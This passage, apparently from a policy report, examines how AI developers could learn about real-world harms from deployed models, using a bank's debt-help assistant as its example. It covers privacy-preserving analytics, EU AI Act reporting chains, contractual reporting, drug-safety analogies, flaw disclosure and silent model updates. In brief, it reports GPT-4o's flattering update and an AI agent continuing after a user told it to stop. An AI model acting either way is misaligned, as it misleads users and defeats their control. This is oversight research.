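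| Secure hardware with noise | Totals with noise | The developer's analysts, who cannot open the chats | The chip maker; the approved program; the classifier |
| Analysis inside the bank's systems | Flagged chats to the bank; a count or warning to the developer | The bank and the developer | The bank's reporting; the developer's software |
| Volunteers | Chats and what happened afterwards | Researchers whom the customer has agreed to help | The volunteers' answers; their similarity to other customers |

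Differential privacy protects the published figures, but somebody still has to hold the raw data. To protect that data, Google uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that even the computer's operator should not be able to look inside. The environment can also issue cryptographic proof of which program it is running. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) combines this hardware with a language model and differential privacy.

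Google's slides for a June 2026 USENIX conference describe a system in which an analyst writes a question for a model, which then labels each transcript inside the protected hardware. The analyst sees only noisy totals, and the system publishes a label only if it applies to enough people's transcripts. In one example, "reminder" and "business meeting" meet this threshold but "alien encounter" does not. Google sets ε at 1 for discovering labels. Because ε is set per user, the guarantee covers everything a person contributes rather than a single message.

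Outsiders can inspect the program, which is better than taking the developer's word. They still rely on the chip, and researchers have breached the security of such hardware before. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes another design that adds cryptography so that privacy depends less on any single party. Neither design makes the labels more accurate, so the resulting counts can still be wrong.

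Analysis inside the bank's own systems suits rare harms better. The bank is the data controller and already has to monitor its customers' outcomes, so its staff can read the five real cases and the 500 false alarms. The bank can then send the developer a count and, if it chooses, an example with the personal details removed. Confidentiality law is also easier to satisfy because the conversations never leave the bank.

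OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already gives the customer the full alert and OpenAI only the alert's category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer can choose to share more to appeal or help an investigation. OpenAI designed the system mainly to catch misuse, but one of its examples is an AI agent that continues after the user has told it to stop. An alert about that would be much closer to evidence of a bad outcome than an alert about misuse.

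But the developer would have to trust the bank's figures. A bank might worry about how the FCA would react if it reported many bad answers, and it could run the check on only some of its conversations. Secure hardware could prove which program ran, but not that the bank had given it every conversation. The bank would also have to let the developer's software read its customers' conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public when OpenAI previewed its system in August 2026.

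The remaining option is to ask customers. A volunteer can agree to let researchers read her conversation, phone her a month later and see the letter from the council. Only this method lets researchers observe the outcome itself. Anthropic already runs interview studies on a similar basis, and may combine people's answers with summaries of how they use Claude.

Volunteers may differ from other customers, though, and people who are ashamed of their debts are probably less likely to take part. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so the bank would have to make clear that customers could refuse and still get help. The sample would also be small. If 2% of 50,000 customers agreed, the researchers could follow 1,000 people. They would expect about ten cases of a harm that affected one customer in 100, and would almost certainly miss a harm that affected one in 100,000.

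## What can deployers be made to report?

A study of volunteers will miss most rare harms, whereas a bank has records on all its customers and has to monitor how they fare. Those records help the developer only if the bank shares information from them, which the law or a contract could require. EU law will require some deployers to report problems to the company that built the product and to the authorities, but the developer of the model inside the product may never hear about them.

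### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on these reports apply to high-risk systems. The debt-help assistant would probably not be one even in the EU, because it ranks bills, while the Act's list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Suppose instead that an Irish bank buys a similar assistant that also decides which customers qualify for a debt consolidation loan. Under the Act, the software firm that sells the assistant is its provider and the bank is its deployer. The developer supplied the model.

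| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Developer and software firm | Agree in writing what information, access and help the developer will give | Software firm |
| 26 | Bank | Monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, report risks and serious incidents | Software firm and authorities |
| 72 | Software firm | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Software firm |
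| 73 | Software firm | Report serious incidents | National authority |

The EU tightened Article 25, which covers the supply chain, in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The written agreement between the supplier and the software firm must now specify the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act, and breaking this rule can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how the developer of an open-weight model could sign an agreement with a firm that downloaded the model without telling anyone.

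If a company turns another provider's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the same article requires the original provider to hand over documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that sells a general chatbot could presumably do that with a line in its terms.

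In both cases, the information travels down the chain towards the bank. Article 25 does not require the software firm to tell the developer how well the assistant works, although the two companies could add that requirement to their agreement.

Article 26 requires deployers to send information back up the supply chain, but only one step, to the system's provider. Deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. If the Irish bank identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the software firm and then the authorities. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, so the Irish bank may not have to set up anything new.

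The software firm writes the instructions, so it can tell the bank what to watch for, and the developer could use the Article 25 agreement to ask the firm for particular checks. For example, a developer worried about loan refusals could ask the firm to have banks record how many they later reverse.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* gives the software firm much the same reporting limits as the Code of Practice gives model developers: 15 days for a serious incident in most cases, ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The two-day limit also applies to widespread breaches of consumers' or other individuals' rights. The time can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so if a bank waited 14 days to tell the software firm, the firm might have only one day left to report it.

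On paper, companies have had to report incidents since August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus delayed high-risk rules including Articles 25 and 26 to those later dates, but it did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems*, from the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists both articles as applicable since then to AI in certain regulated products.

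For the Irish bank, December 2027 seems the realistic start date. The Commission does not have to publish its guidance on monitoring plans until September 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if somebody substantially modifies it after the start date. A bank could therefore install the assistant in November 2027 and owe no reports about it for years. It is unclear whether switching to a new version of the underlying model would count as a substantial modification.

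### Where the report stops

Suppose the Irish bank discovers that its assistant has been refusing loans to people from one ethnic group. This could be a serious incident because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The bank tells the software firm, and the firm reports to the Irish authority. The authority informs the Commission and the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. None of them has to tell the developer, even if the model caused the problem and is causing it at 50 other banks.

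The developer is most likely to find out about the incident during the investigation that follows. The software firm must assess the risk and correct the fault, and may need the developer's help to establish whether the fault is in the model. Until it has told the authorities, the firm must also avoid altering the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. A developer that doesn't know about the incident could accidentally destroy the evidence by updating or retiring the model.

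The chain can be even shorter if the bank puts its own name on the assistant, because Article 25 can then make the bank the provider. The bank then has to report incidents to the authority but has nobody further up the chain to tell. When a developer builds the whole system itself, most incident reports go to the AI Office under the Omnibus, but the developer is the provider and already knows about the incidents.

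Ordinary financial harm, such as a customer's bailiffs' fees, mostly falls outside these rules, as it does under the Code of Practice. Financial services firms that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws would report only fundamental-rights incidents under the Act, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system. It is odd for such a system to leave out the model's developer, the company best placed to correct a fault in many products at once. The Commission could fix this without much extra work by requiring the authority or the provider to forward a summary to the developer.

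### Reporting by contract

A developer can also write reporting duties into its terms of service, which would cover the UK bank too. So far, developers have used their terms mainly to control what customers do with a model. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review certain advice, including financial advice, before a consumer sees it. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars tailored advice that needs a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Neither policy requires the deployer to report how its customers fared, and a bank could break either rule without the developer noticing.

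Clauses that require customers to notify the developer usually cover security. OpenAI's business terms, for instance, have required customers to notify it promptly if they learn of unauthorised access to their accounts. Under such a clause, a customer whose system gave a thousand wrong answers about council tax would not have to report them.

Audit rights usually belong to the bank. Under the GDPR, a processor must let the controller audit it, and financial regulators expect banks to secure similar rights over important suppliers. A developer's demand to inspect a bank's complaints would therefore be unusual. Business software provides a partial precedent, since suppliers have long audited customers to count how many people use a licence, but counting users is much less intrusive than reading complaints.

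A developer could instead make reporting a condition of access. Anthropic already does something similar by requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, even on other companies' clouds. Paying for information is gentler. In 2025, OpenAI gave some API customers free daily usage if they shared their prompts and outputs. A discount for banks that sent in a quarterly report would work the same way and cost the developer little if the reports improved the model.

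The debt-help developer also has no contract with the bank. It would have to require the software firm, perhaps through the cloud platform, to include the reporting clause in the firm's contract with the bank. English law allows the developer to enforce such a clause directly if the contract says so. The clause would need to require at least regular reports, a deadline for telling the developer about serious cases, and that the relevant conversations be kept while somebody investigates. In return, the bank would probably want the developer to promise not to train on the reports or use them to design a competing product.

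Developers would find a reporting requirement awkward to enforce. Cutting off a bank because its report was late would also cut off the bank's customers, so the developer might do better to withdraw the discount. If only one developer insisted on reports, some deployers would move to a rival or to an open-weight model. The open-weight model's developer could put the same clause in its licence, but it would not know which deployers to pursue for reports. This is a fair argument for a legal duty to report, which would bind every deployer in an industry whichever model it used.

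### A minimal report

Deployers are more likely to complete a short report. The UK bank could send the following one each quarter. The figures are invented.

| Field | Entry for April to June | What the developer could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Tells customers in arrears which bills to pay first; no staff review | Everything |
| Model version | Version A until 14 May, then version B | Everything |
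| Volume | 125,000 conversations with 20,000 customers | The figures, or a range |
| Complaints | 60 about the assistant, 9 of them about wrong advice | Totals |
| Overturned decisions | Staff checked 400 replies chosen at random and corrected 12 | Totals |
| Results by customer group | 5 corrections in 80 replies to vulnerable customers; 7 in 320 replies to others | Totals, with very small groups merged |
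| Incidents | One customer lost the right to pay council tax by instalments | A count, and details with personal information removed |

The model version takes seconds to record and may be the most useful field. If staff corrected 3 of the 200 replies they checked before the update and 9 of the 200 they checked afterwards, the error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. The rise could be chance, but it is a good reason for the developer to rerun its tests on debt questions. Without the version, the developer would see only 12 corrections in 400 replies, a 3% error rate, and could not tell that the rate rose after its update. The software firm should also record changes to its system prompt, since those could have caused the rise too.

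The developer also needs to know how many cases each count came from. Nine complaints about wrong advice would be a lot from 500 customers and very few from 20,000. The figure for overturned decisions means little unless the bank says how it chose the replies to check. The Irish bank's equivalent might be the number of loan refusals that staff reversed on appeal, but people who appeal are not typical of everyone the assistant refused.

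The developer would have to define what deployers should count. One bank might count every reply that put the credit card first, while another counted only those that cost somebody money. If the developer added the two figures, the total would be meaningless. The developer could prevent this by sending all its deployers the same definition and a few worked examples.

Most of these fields are totals, which the bank can usually share without identifying anyone, but incidents and small groups are exceptions. A report that one deaf customer in Carlisle had lost her instalments could identify her even without her name. Merging small groups solves that problem, though the bank should keep the full breakdown for its own monitoring.

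Breaking down results by disability or ethnicity also involves sensitive data. In the EU, the Omnibus now allows deployers of AI systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect or correct serious bias. They must first rule out other data, including synthetic data, and they may not give other parties access to the records. The Irish bank could therefore calculate the error rate for disabled customers and send the developer the result without the records, but the new rule does not oblige it to do so.

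The incident in the table would appear only if the customer complained or the bank phoned her some weeks later.

### Reasons not to report

A bank that reports 12 wrong answers creates a document that a customer's lawyer or the FCA might later ask for. Receiving the report is also risky for the developer, because it can no longer claim it was unaware of the problem. So both companies might prefer a contract without a reporting clause.

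A practice from US aviation could reduce this fear. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. A similar rule could protect a bank from a fine based on its own prompt report. It should still let customers claim compensation, because otherwise the people harmed by the advice would bear the cost of encouraging the bank to report.

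A more practical objection is that reporting would reveal commercial secrets. Volumes and complaint rates show which AI products are succeeding, and some developers sell products that compete with those of their customers. An independent body could collect reports from many banks and give the developer only combined figures for each model version, but this would not conceal a bank's figures if it were the only one using that version.

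If each check takes ten minutes, checking 400 replies a quarter would take about 67 hours of staff time. A large bank could afford that, and it needs much of the same evidence for the Consumer Duty. A small debt charity that ran its own assistant might not have the staff, so a legal duty would need a lower requirement for small deployers.

The hardest problem is that a deployer may not realise it has anything to report. The customer's card payment looks like a success in the bank's records, and when the council chases her for the unpaid tax, nobody asks whether a chatbot advised her. Even if the bank finds the bad reply, its staff may blame the software firm's instructions rather than the model. A reporting rule should therefore cover suspected links. Article 73 partly does this by requiring the provider to report once a link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely.

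### What medicine learned from reporting

Medicine relies on reports of suspected harm. In the UK, the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, lets doctors and patients report a suspected side effect without having to prove that the drug caused it.

Most side effects never reach such systems. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated how many reactions went unreported. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so ten reports could represent about 56 cases or 500. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

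In *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009) reviewed studies of why health professionals under-report side effects. Nearly all the studies linked under-reporting to ignorance, such as a belief that only severe reactions need reporting. About two-thirds linked it to doubt about whether the drug was the cause. These professionals had training in side effects. Bank staff have had no comparable training in how a language model can go wrong, so they would probably report even less.

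Medical devices are a closer comparison because the organization using the product is often a hospital, much as the bank uses the model. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990. Hospitals now have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. The bank has no comparable duty to report to the model's developer.

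US rules require most medical devices to carry a unique identifier, so a hospital can report exactly which product failed. A bank's chatbot rarely shows customers which model they are using, let alone which version. A developer might also replace its model several times before anyone noticed a pattern, whereas a drug's formula stays the same from year to year.

Reports can still reveal a problem when nobody knows how many people use the product. Drug regulators compare the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix about all the others, using a proportional reporting ratio:

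PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here, *a* is the number of reports about the drug that mention a particular reaction, and *b* is the number that don't. The letters *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) suggested investigating when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and the difference is statistically significant.

The same calculation would work for AI models. Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about one model, and 30 are about the model giving the wrong order for paying debts. Of 2,000 reports about other models, 60 are about the same mistake. The shares are 15% and 3%, so the ratio is 5. That gives the regulator a good reason to test the model. The ratio doesn't measure the rate of harm, because the regulator doesn't know how many people used the model. The regulator could also miss a model that was worse than its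 rivals at everything, since its mix of complaints might look normal. News coverage of one mistake could raise the ratio by encouraging more people to report it.

Spontaneous reports work best for detecting unusual harms. Doctors linked thalidomide to limb defects partly because such defects were otherwise so rare. Unpaid council tax is common among people in arrears, so an extra thousand cases caused by a chatbot might go unnoticed. Reports alone are therefore unlikely to reveal bad debt advice, even though the harm to each customer can be serious.

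### Reports from the public

If deployers will not report, the people affected could do so themselves. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which members of the public report bad experiences with a particular AI product. Whoever runs the system combines the reports over time to find patterns, and decides in advance what kind of pattern would lead to action. The researchers know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

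Their main example happened without any formal system. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking medication. OpenAI, which had not found the problem in time through its own tests, withdrew the update by 29 April. But flattery affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots, which helped the complaints spread. Complaints about a chatbot that ranked council tax debt below credit card debt would be much less likely to spread.

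Combining the reports matters as much as collecting them. US health agencies search VAERS, a national database of suspected vaccine reactions, for reactions that are reported unusually often. After doctors noticed heart inflammation in people who had received Covid-19 vaccines, analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the increased risk was in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start could have confirmed this sooner. Breaking down reports about the debt-help assistant in a similar way might show, for example, that it mostly misled people with irregular incomes.

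The paper contrasts VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the company concerned for a reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation prompted by patterns in that database. That may understate the database's influence, because the bureau has long said that complaints help it decide which companies to examine. The concern about settling complaints one at a time is still reasonable, because a bank could compensate 50 customers individually without asking whether the model had given them all the same advice.

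Who runs a reporting system affects what it can find and what is done about the findings. A developer can compare reports with its own records and change the model, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. A deployer knows its product well and can put pressure on the supplier. In a study that Dai and colleagues cite, a hospital system collected clinicians' feedback on an AI tool that writes up medical appointments and found errors that could affect patients' safety. An outside organisation is more independent but has little information beyond the reports, and its funding may run out.

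A debt charity might be well placed to report what happens after people use the debt-help assistant. Its advisers already see the council's letters, so they could ask each client whether a chatbot had influenced which bills they paid. The bank's app could give every conversation a reference code identifying the model version. With the client's permission, the charity could send that code to the developer without involving the bank's complaints department, which would connect the advice with what happened afterwards.

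The charity would see only people who got into difficulty and asked for help. It could not tell the developer how many others had received good advice, or how many had lost money and never called. Some groups of people also report more often than others, and campaigners or competitors could submit false reports. If the charity checked its figures every week, it would eventually find an apparent pattern by chance. Sequential statistical tests allow for repeated checks, but Dai and colleagues say that extending them to more complex settings is still an open problem.

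### Reports from people who test the model

In coordinated flaw disclosure, someone who finds a fault in a model reports it privately to the companies that can fix it, and usually gives them time to do so before publishing. The fault can be reported even if it has harmed no one. Security researchers have worked this way for years. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes extending the practice to general-purpose AI, with standard report forms, legal protection for good-faith testers, and a centre that passes each report to every company affected.

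A debt adviser could ask the assistant the same question 20 times and find that it put the credit card first in 14 of the replies. A coordination centre could send that result to the bank, the software firm and the developer at once, so no single company could block the report by ignoring it. If other developers' models made the same mistake, the centre could warn those developers too. The developer could try to reproduce the result, which makes it more useful than a bare complaint that the advice was bad.

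The fault might still be hard to reproduce. The adviser cannot see the system prompt, and the developer may not have it either, so the model might answer correctly when the developer tries the question without it. The bank offers the assistant only to customers in arrears, so an adviser would need a willing customer or a test account from the bank. The bank's terms might also forbid automated testing, which is why legal protection for testers matters.

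Dai and colleagues point out that flaw disclosure usually deals with one fault at a time and does not combine reports to find wider patterns. The adviser's 14 bad replies would prove that the fault existed, but would not show how many customers had asked the question or paid the wrong bill as a result.

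## Can tests stand in for observed outcomes?

A debt adviser can run a small test by asking the assistant the same question 20 times. The developer could run a far larger one, without waiting for anyone to report a problem, by asking its model 10,000 times whether to pay council tax or a credit card first. If every answer was right, the developer would like to tell the bank that its customers will get good advice. The test supports that claim more strongly the more closely it resembles what happens when a worried customer opens the app.

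### A ladder of evidence

Evidence about a model forms a rough ladder, with exam-style questions at the bottom and records of what happened to people at the top. For the debt-help assistant, the rungs might look like this:

| Rung | What it would involve | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | The model answers 500 questions about debt that have fixed answers | Conversation with a person |
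| Simulated users | A second model plays customers in arrears | The vague and partial way real people describe their finances |
| Trial with real people | Volunteers use the assistant to decide which bills an invented debtor should pay | The pressure of owing the money themselves |
| Pilot with the bank | The bank offers the assistant to 1,000 customers and staff review the chats | What the customers did next |
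| Follow-up | The bank or a researcher finds out months later who fell behind on council tax | What would have happened without the assistant, unless the bank chose at random who was offered it |

The developer can reach the first two rungs alone, and the third if it pays for volunteers. It needs the bank for the fourth rung and above.

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), a group of Google staff and two outside health researchers, describe a similar progression for medical AI in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. They consider benchmark questions necessary as a start but unable to validate real-world performance, partly because the questions may have leaked into the model's training data. They would like monitoring after release to extend to people's health, but warn that this may not be possible because separate organisations hold the data.

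### The Oxford study

The best-known evidence that different levels of evidence can conflict comes from a University of Oxford-led study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine.

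Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time and chose the right action 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming a condition.

Accuracy appears from the transcripts to have fallen in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, well below 95%, often because participants had left out details in the written scenario. Many participants then left the right suggestion out of their final answer, perhaps because it came with several wrong ones.

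Testing with simulated users would have given little warning of the problems real users had. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, and their results did not reliably predict how real people did with each model.

The participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully than someone paid a small amount to read about it. But the first stage has a parallel in debt advice. A test prompt that lists every bill does not show how the model would advise a customer who mentions only her credit card because that is the company phoning her.

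### Has the gap narrowed?

The models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Later trials differ too much in design to show exactly how far the gap has shrunk, but they provide evidence about each of the two stages separately.

The first stage looks fixable. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users who had described their own symptoms to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, mostly by asking follow-up questions, and were about 28% more accurate on average. In 72% to 78% of cases in those four groups, the chatbot's list of five possible conditions matched what a healthcare provider had told the user.

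That result is based on the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis, and they may differ from those who never saw a doctor. Breda and colleagues also scored the chatbot's list, whereas the Oxford team scored the person's conclusion. The Breda figures therefore can't show whether users believed the right item on the list or acted on it.

A smaller study followed patients for longer. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, on 100 real patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. In earlier tests with actors playing patients, AMIE had performed about as well as doctors. A doctor watched every chat in the clinic study and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the patients' records and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included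 the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Assessors who didn't know which treatment plans came from AMIE rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective.

AMIE's promising results with actors held up fairly well with patients. But the clinic selected its patients more carefully than a bank could select its customers in arrears. It excluded people with mental health complaints, people known to be pregnant and people whose main language wasn't English, and it required everyone to use a computer rather than a phone.

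The second stage, from good advice to a good decision, has been harder to improve, even when the users are doctors. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 US physicians to write treatment plans with and without GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with the model, but they still scored below leading models working alone because they often left out good recommendations the model had made. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three other randomised trials, the latest from 2026, in which doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

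If trained doctors discard good advice from a strong model, a frightened customer probably will too. A better model gives better advice, but a developer that tests only the model will tend to overestimate how much of that advice people use when they decide.

### Outcomes in live use

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, came much closer to the top of the ladder. In a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a large Chinese hospital, they randomly chose which patients could use a chatbot before seeing the doctor. They then linked the chat logs to the hospital's records, a link that a developer cannot make on its own.

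Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. The offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Among patients who used the chatbot, the estimated effects were a 27-point fall in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in testing. Patients who were offered it were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, though that difference could be due to chance.

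The chatbot's use of warnings helps explain the pattern. In the logs, it attached warnings to about 70% of its general mentions of medication and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' worries about legal liability, since a developer is more likely to face a claim over a bad drug recommendation than over an unnecessary scan.

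A medical benchmark would probably not have predicted any of this. Benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong, and each warning about side effects may well have been right. The effect came from thousands of defensible answers that all leaned the same way. A developer that read the logs could have guessed the direction of the effect but not its size, which depended on the doctors. Doctors who said they were open to patients' views changed their prescribing, while those who insisted on their own authority largely did not.

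The researchers do not say whether the patients were better off. Fewer antibiotics may mean less overuse, or it may mean that some patients went without treatment they needed. Observing an outcome is of little use until somebody has decided which outcome is good, as the FCA found with firms that collected plenty of data without defining what they were looking for.

In another live study, OpenAI worked with Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, on an assistant that warned clinicians about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered nearly 40,000 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant, but patients' reports of whether they had recovered showed no significant difference. Many patients recover whatever the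 clinician does, so better decisions can be hard to detect in patient outcomes.

Much larger datasets often don't record what people did. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions with a public symptom checker in 2025, but records only what users said they intended to do afterwards. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on people using chatbots to assess their own symptoms also relied largely on intentions.

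Follow-up would be even harder for the debt-help assistant, because the bank has no record of the unpaid council tax. A credit file wouldn't help much either, since council tax arrears don't normally appear on one.

### Why test scores fail to transfer

A product can differ from a test in how questions are phrased as well as in who asks them, and the phrasing affects results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six leading models on 60 medical cases, first in a structured format and then in natural language. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.8% to 78.7%, but the models underrated the urgency of 50% of the emergencies in natural language, compared with 16.7% in the structured format. A developer that published only the average would leave out the change most likely to hurt someone.

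Wu and colleagues similarly found that every model's score fell when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the treatment.

The system prompt can matter as much as the model. In the Fitbit study, instructing the chatbot to ask more questions was enough to make it considerably more accurate. The effect of an instruction can also depend on the rest of the product. Wu and colleagues found that prompting general-purpose models to give complete recommendations improved their scores, but similar prompts lowered the scores of specialist clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering.

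A test of the model alone can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well it performs with connected tools. The specialist tools made fewer serious errors than the leading general-purpose models. If the software firm had connected the debt-help assistant to StepChange's list of priority debts, the assistant might have given the right answer even though the model alone got it wrong. If the firm had connected it only to the customer's card account, the assistant might have considered only the card balance.

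Fine-tuning can change the behaviour that the developer tested. Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further training could weaken a model's safeguards even when the new training data was harmless. A software firm that fine-tuned the model on polite conversations from the bank's call centre might unintentionally change how the model ranked debts. The developer's earlier test results would then describe a model that the bank was not using.

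### Silent updates

The developer can also change the model itself. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) uses its title as a term for changes that materially affect a system's behaviour and are not publicly disclosed. These include new weights, system prompts, safety filters and rules for choosing which model answers a question.

Researchers scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on up to 29 questions about what the companies disclose. They used public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access, and also examined seven companies that host models. The nine developers earned 44% of the available points on average, with OpenAI earning the most points and Meta the fewest.

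| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model versions | 9 |
| Release notes | 8 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| A list showing which version each general model name currently points to | 2 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the model now answering is the one in the safety report | 0 |

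The last row matters most for a bank. Most of these developers publish serious safety tests, but no outsider can verify that the results describe the model the bank's customers talk to. Anthropic was the only developer that even partly identified the version it tested, and some of the results in its report came from other internal versions.

A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. A model can also differ between suppliers. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and most of the hosts do not disclose whether they have reduced the numerical precision of a model's weights. Reducing precision makes a model cheaper to run and can change its answers.

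Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their results do not show how often developers change models in secret. One person did the scoring, although a co-author later checked the evidence. They also found that six of the nine developers have terms that forbid or could discourage independent benchmarking, which makes secret changes harder for others to detect.

Better disclosure is possible. The hosting company Replicate gives each model version an identifier computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the files are identical. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers fully retest a model after a large change in its abilities, update its documentation when its behaviour drifts, and log any change to components such as filters or system prompts.

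This problem is easier for the developer than for the bank, because the developer knows what it changed. It can record which model version each test covered. Without that record, a good test result from March is weak evidence about advice given in June, because the model may have changed in between.

### Testing with a bank's customers

The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme lets a firm test the whole assistant on the people who will use it. Under the January 2026 *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, the firm first discusses the intended outcome and the main risks with the FCA and its technical partner, Advai. They then review how the firm plans to test and monitor the system. Finally, the firm runs the system with real customers, monitors it against the agreed risks and measures, and assesses the findings with the FCA.

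Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* lists debt resolution among the uses the scheme covers, so the debt-help assistant would fit. The bank could agree in advance to phone a sample of customers about their council tax. Each group of firms tests for about six months, which is long enough for a missed instalment to lead to a court order but far too short to show the results of pension advice.

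The scheme tests the system as a firm deploys it, including the model, its controls and the staff who oversee it. Towers (2026), in *AI Live Testing*, an article for the FCA, says the regulator thinks the risks and benefits of AI can be understood only in the context of a particular use. Testing in context suits an outcome duty, but it limits what a developer can learn from the results. A successful trial at one bank would be evidence about that bank's assistant, but only weak evidence about another assistant built on the same model.

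A developer can apply directly if its models are material to financial services. So far, most participants have been financial firms and smaller technology companies. The first group to take part included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) named Barclays, Experian and UBS among the eight firms in the second group, which began testing in April. Neither list includes a leading developer of general-purpose models. A developer that does not take part will see the results only if the bank shares them, so it would do well to ask for them in its contract with the bank before the trial starts.

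Firms had asked for help with some of the same problems. In the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), respondents warned that models can behave very differently in use than in tests, and some wanted firms to track changes in customers' outcomes as well as in the model.

It is too early to know how well the scheme produces that evidence. The FCA first planned to publish its evaluation in late 2026 but now expects to publish in the first quarter of 2027. Taking part does not certify a system as compliant, and the FCA can remove a firm whose use of AI changes materially.

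### What a developer can claim from a test

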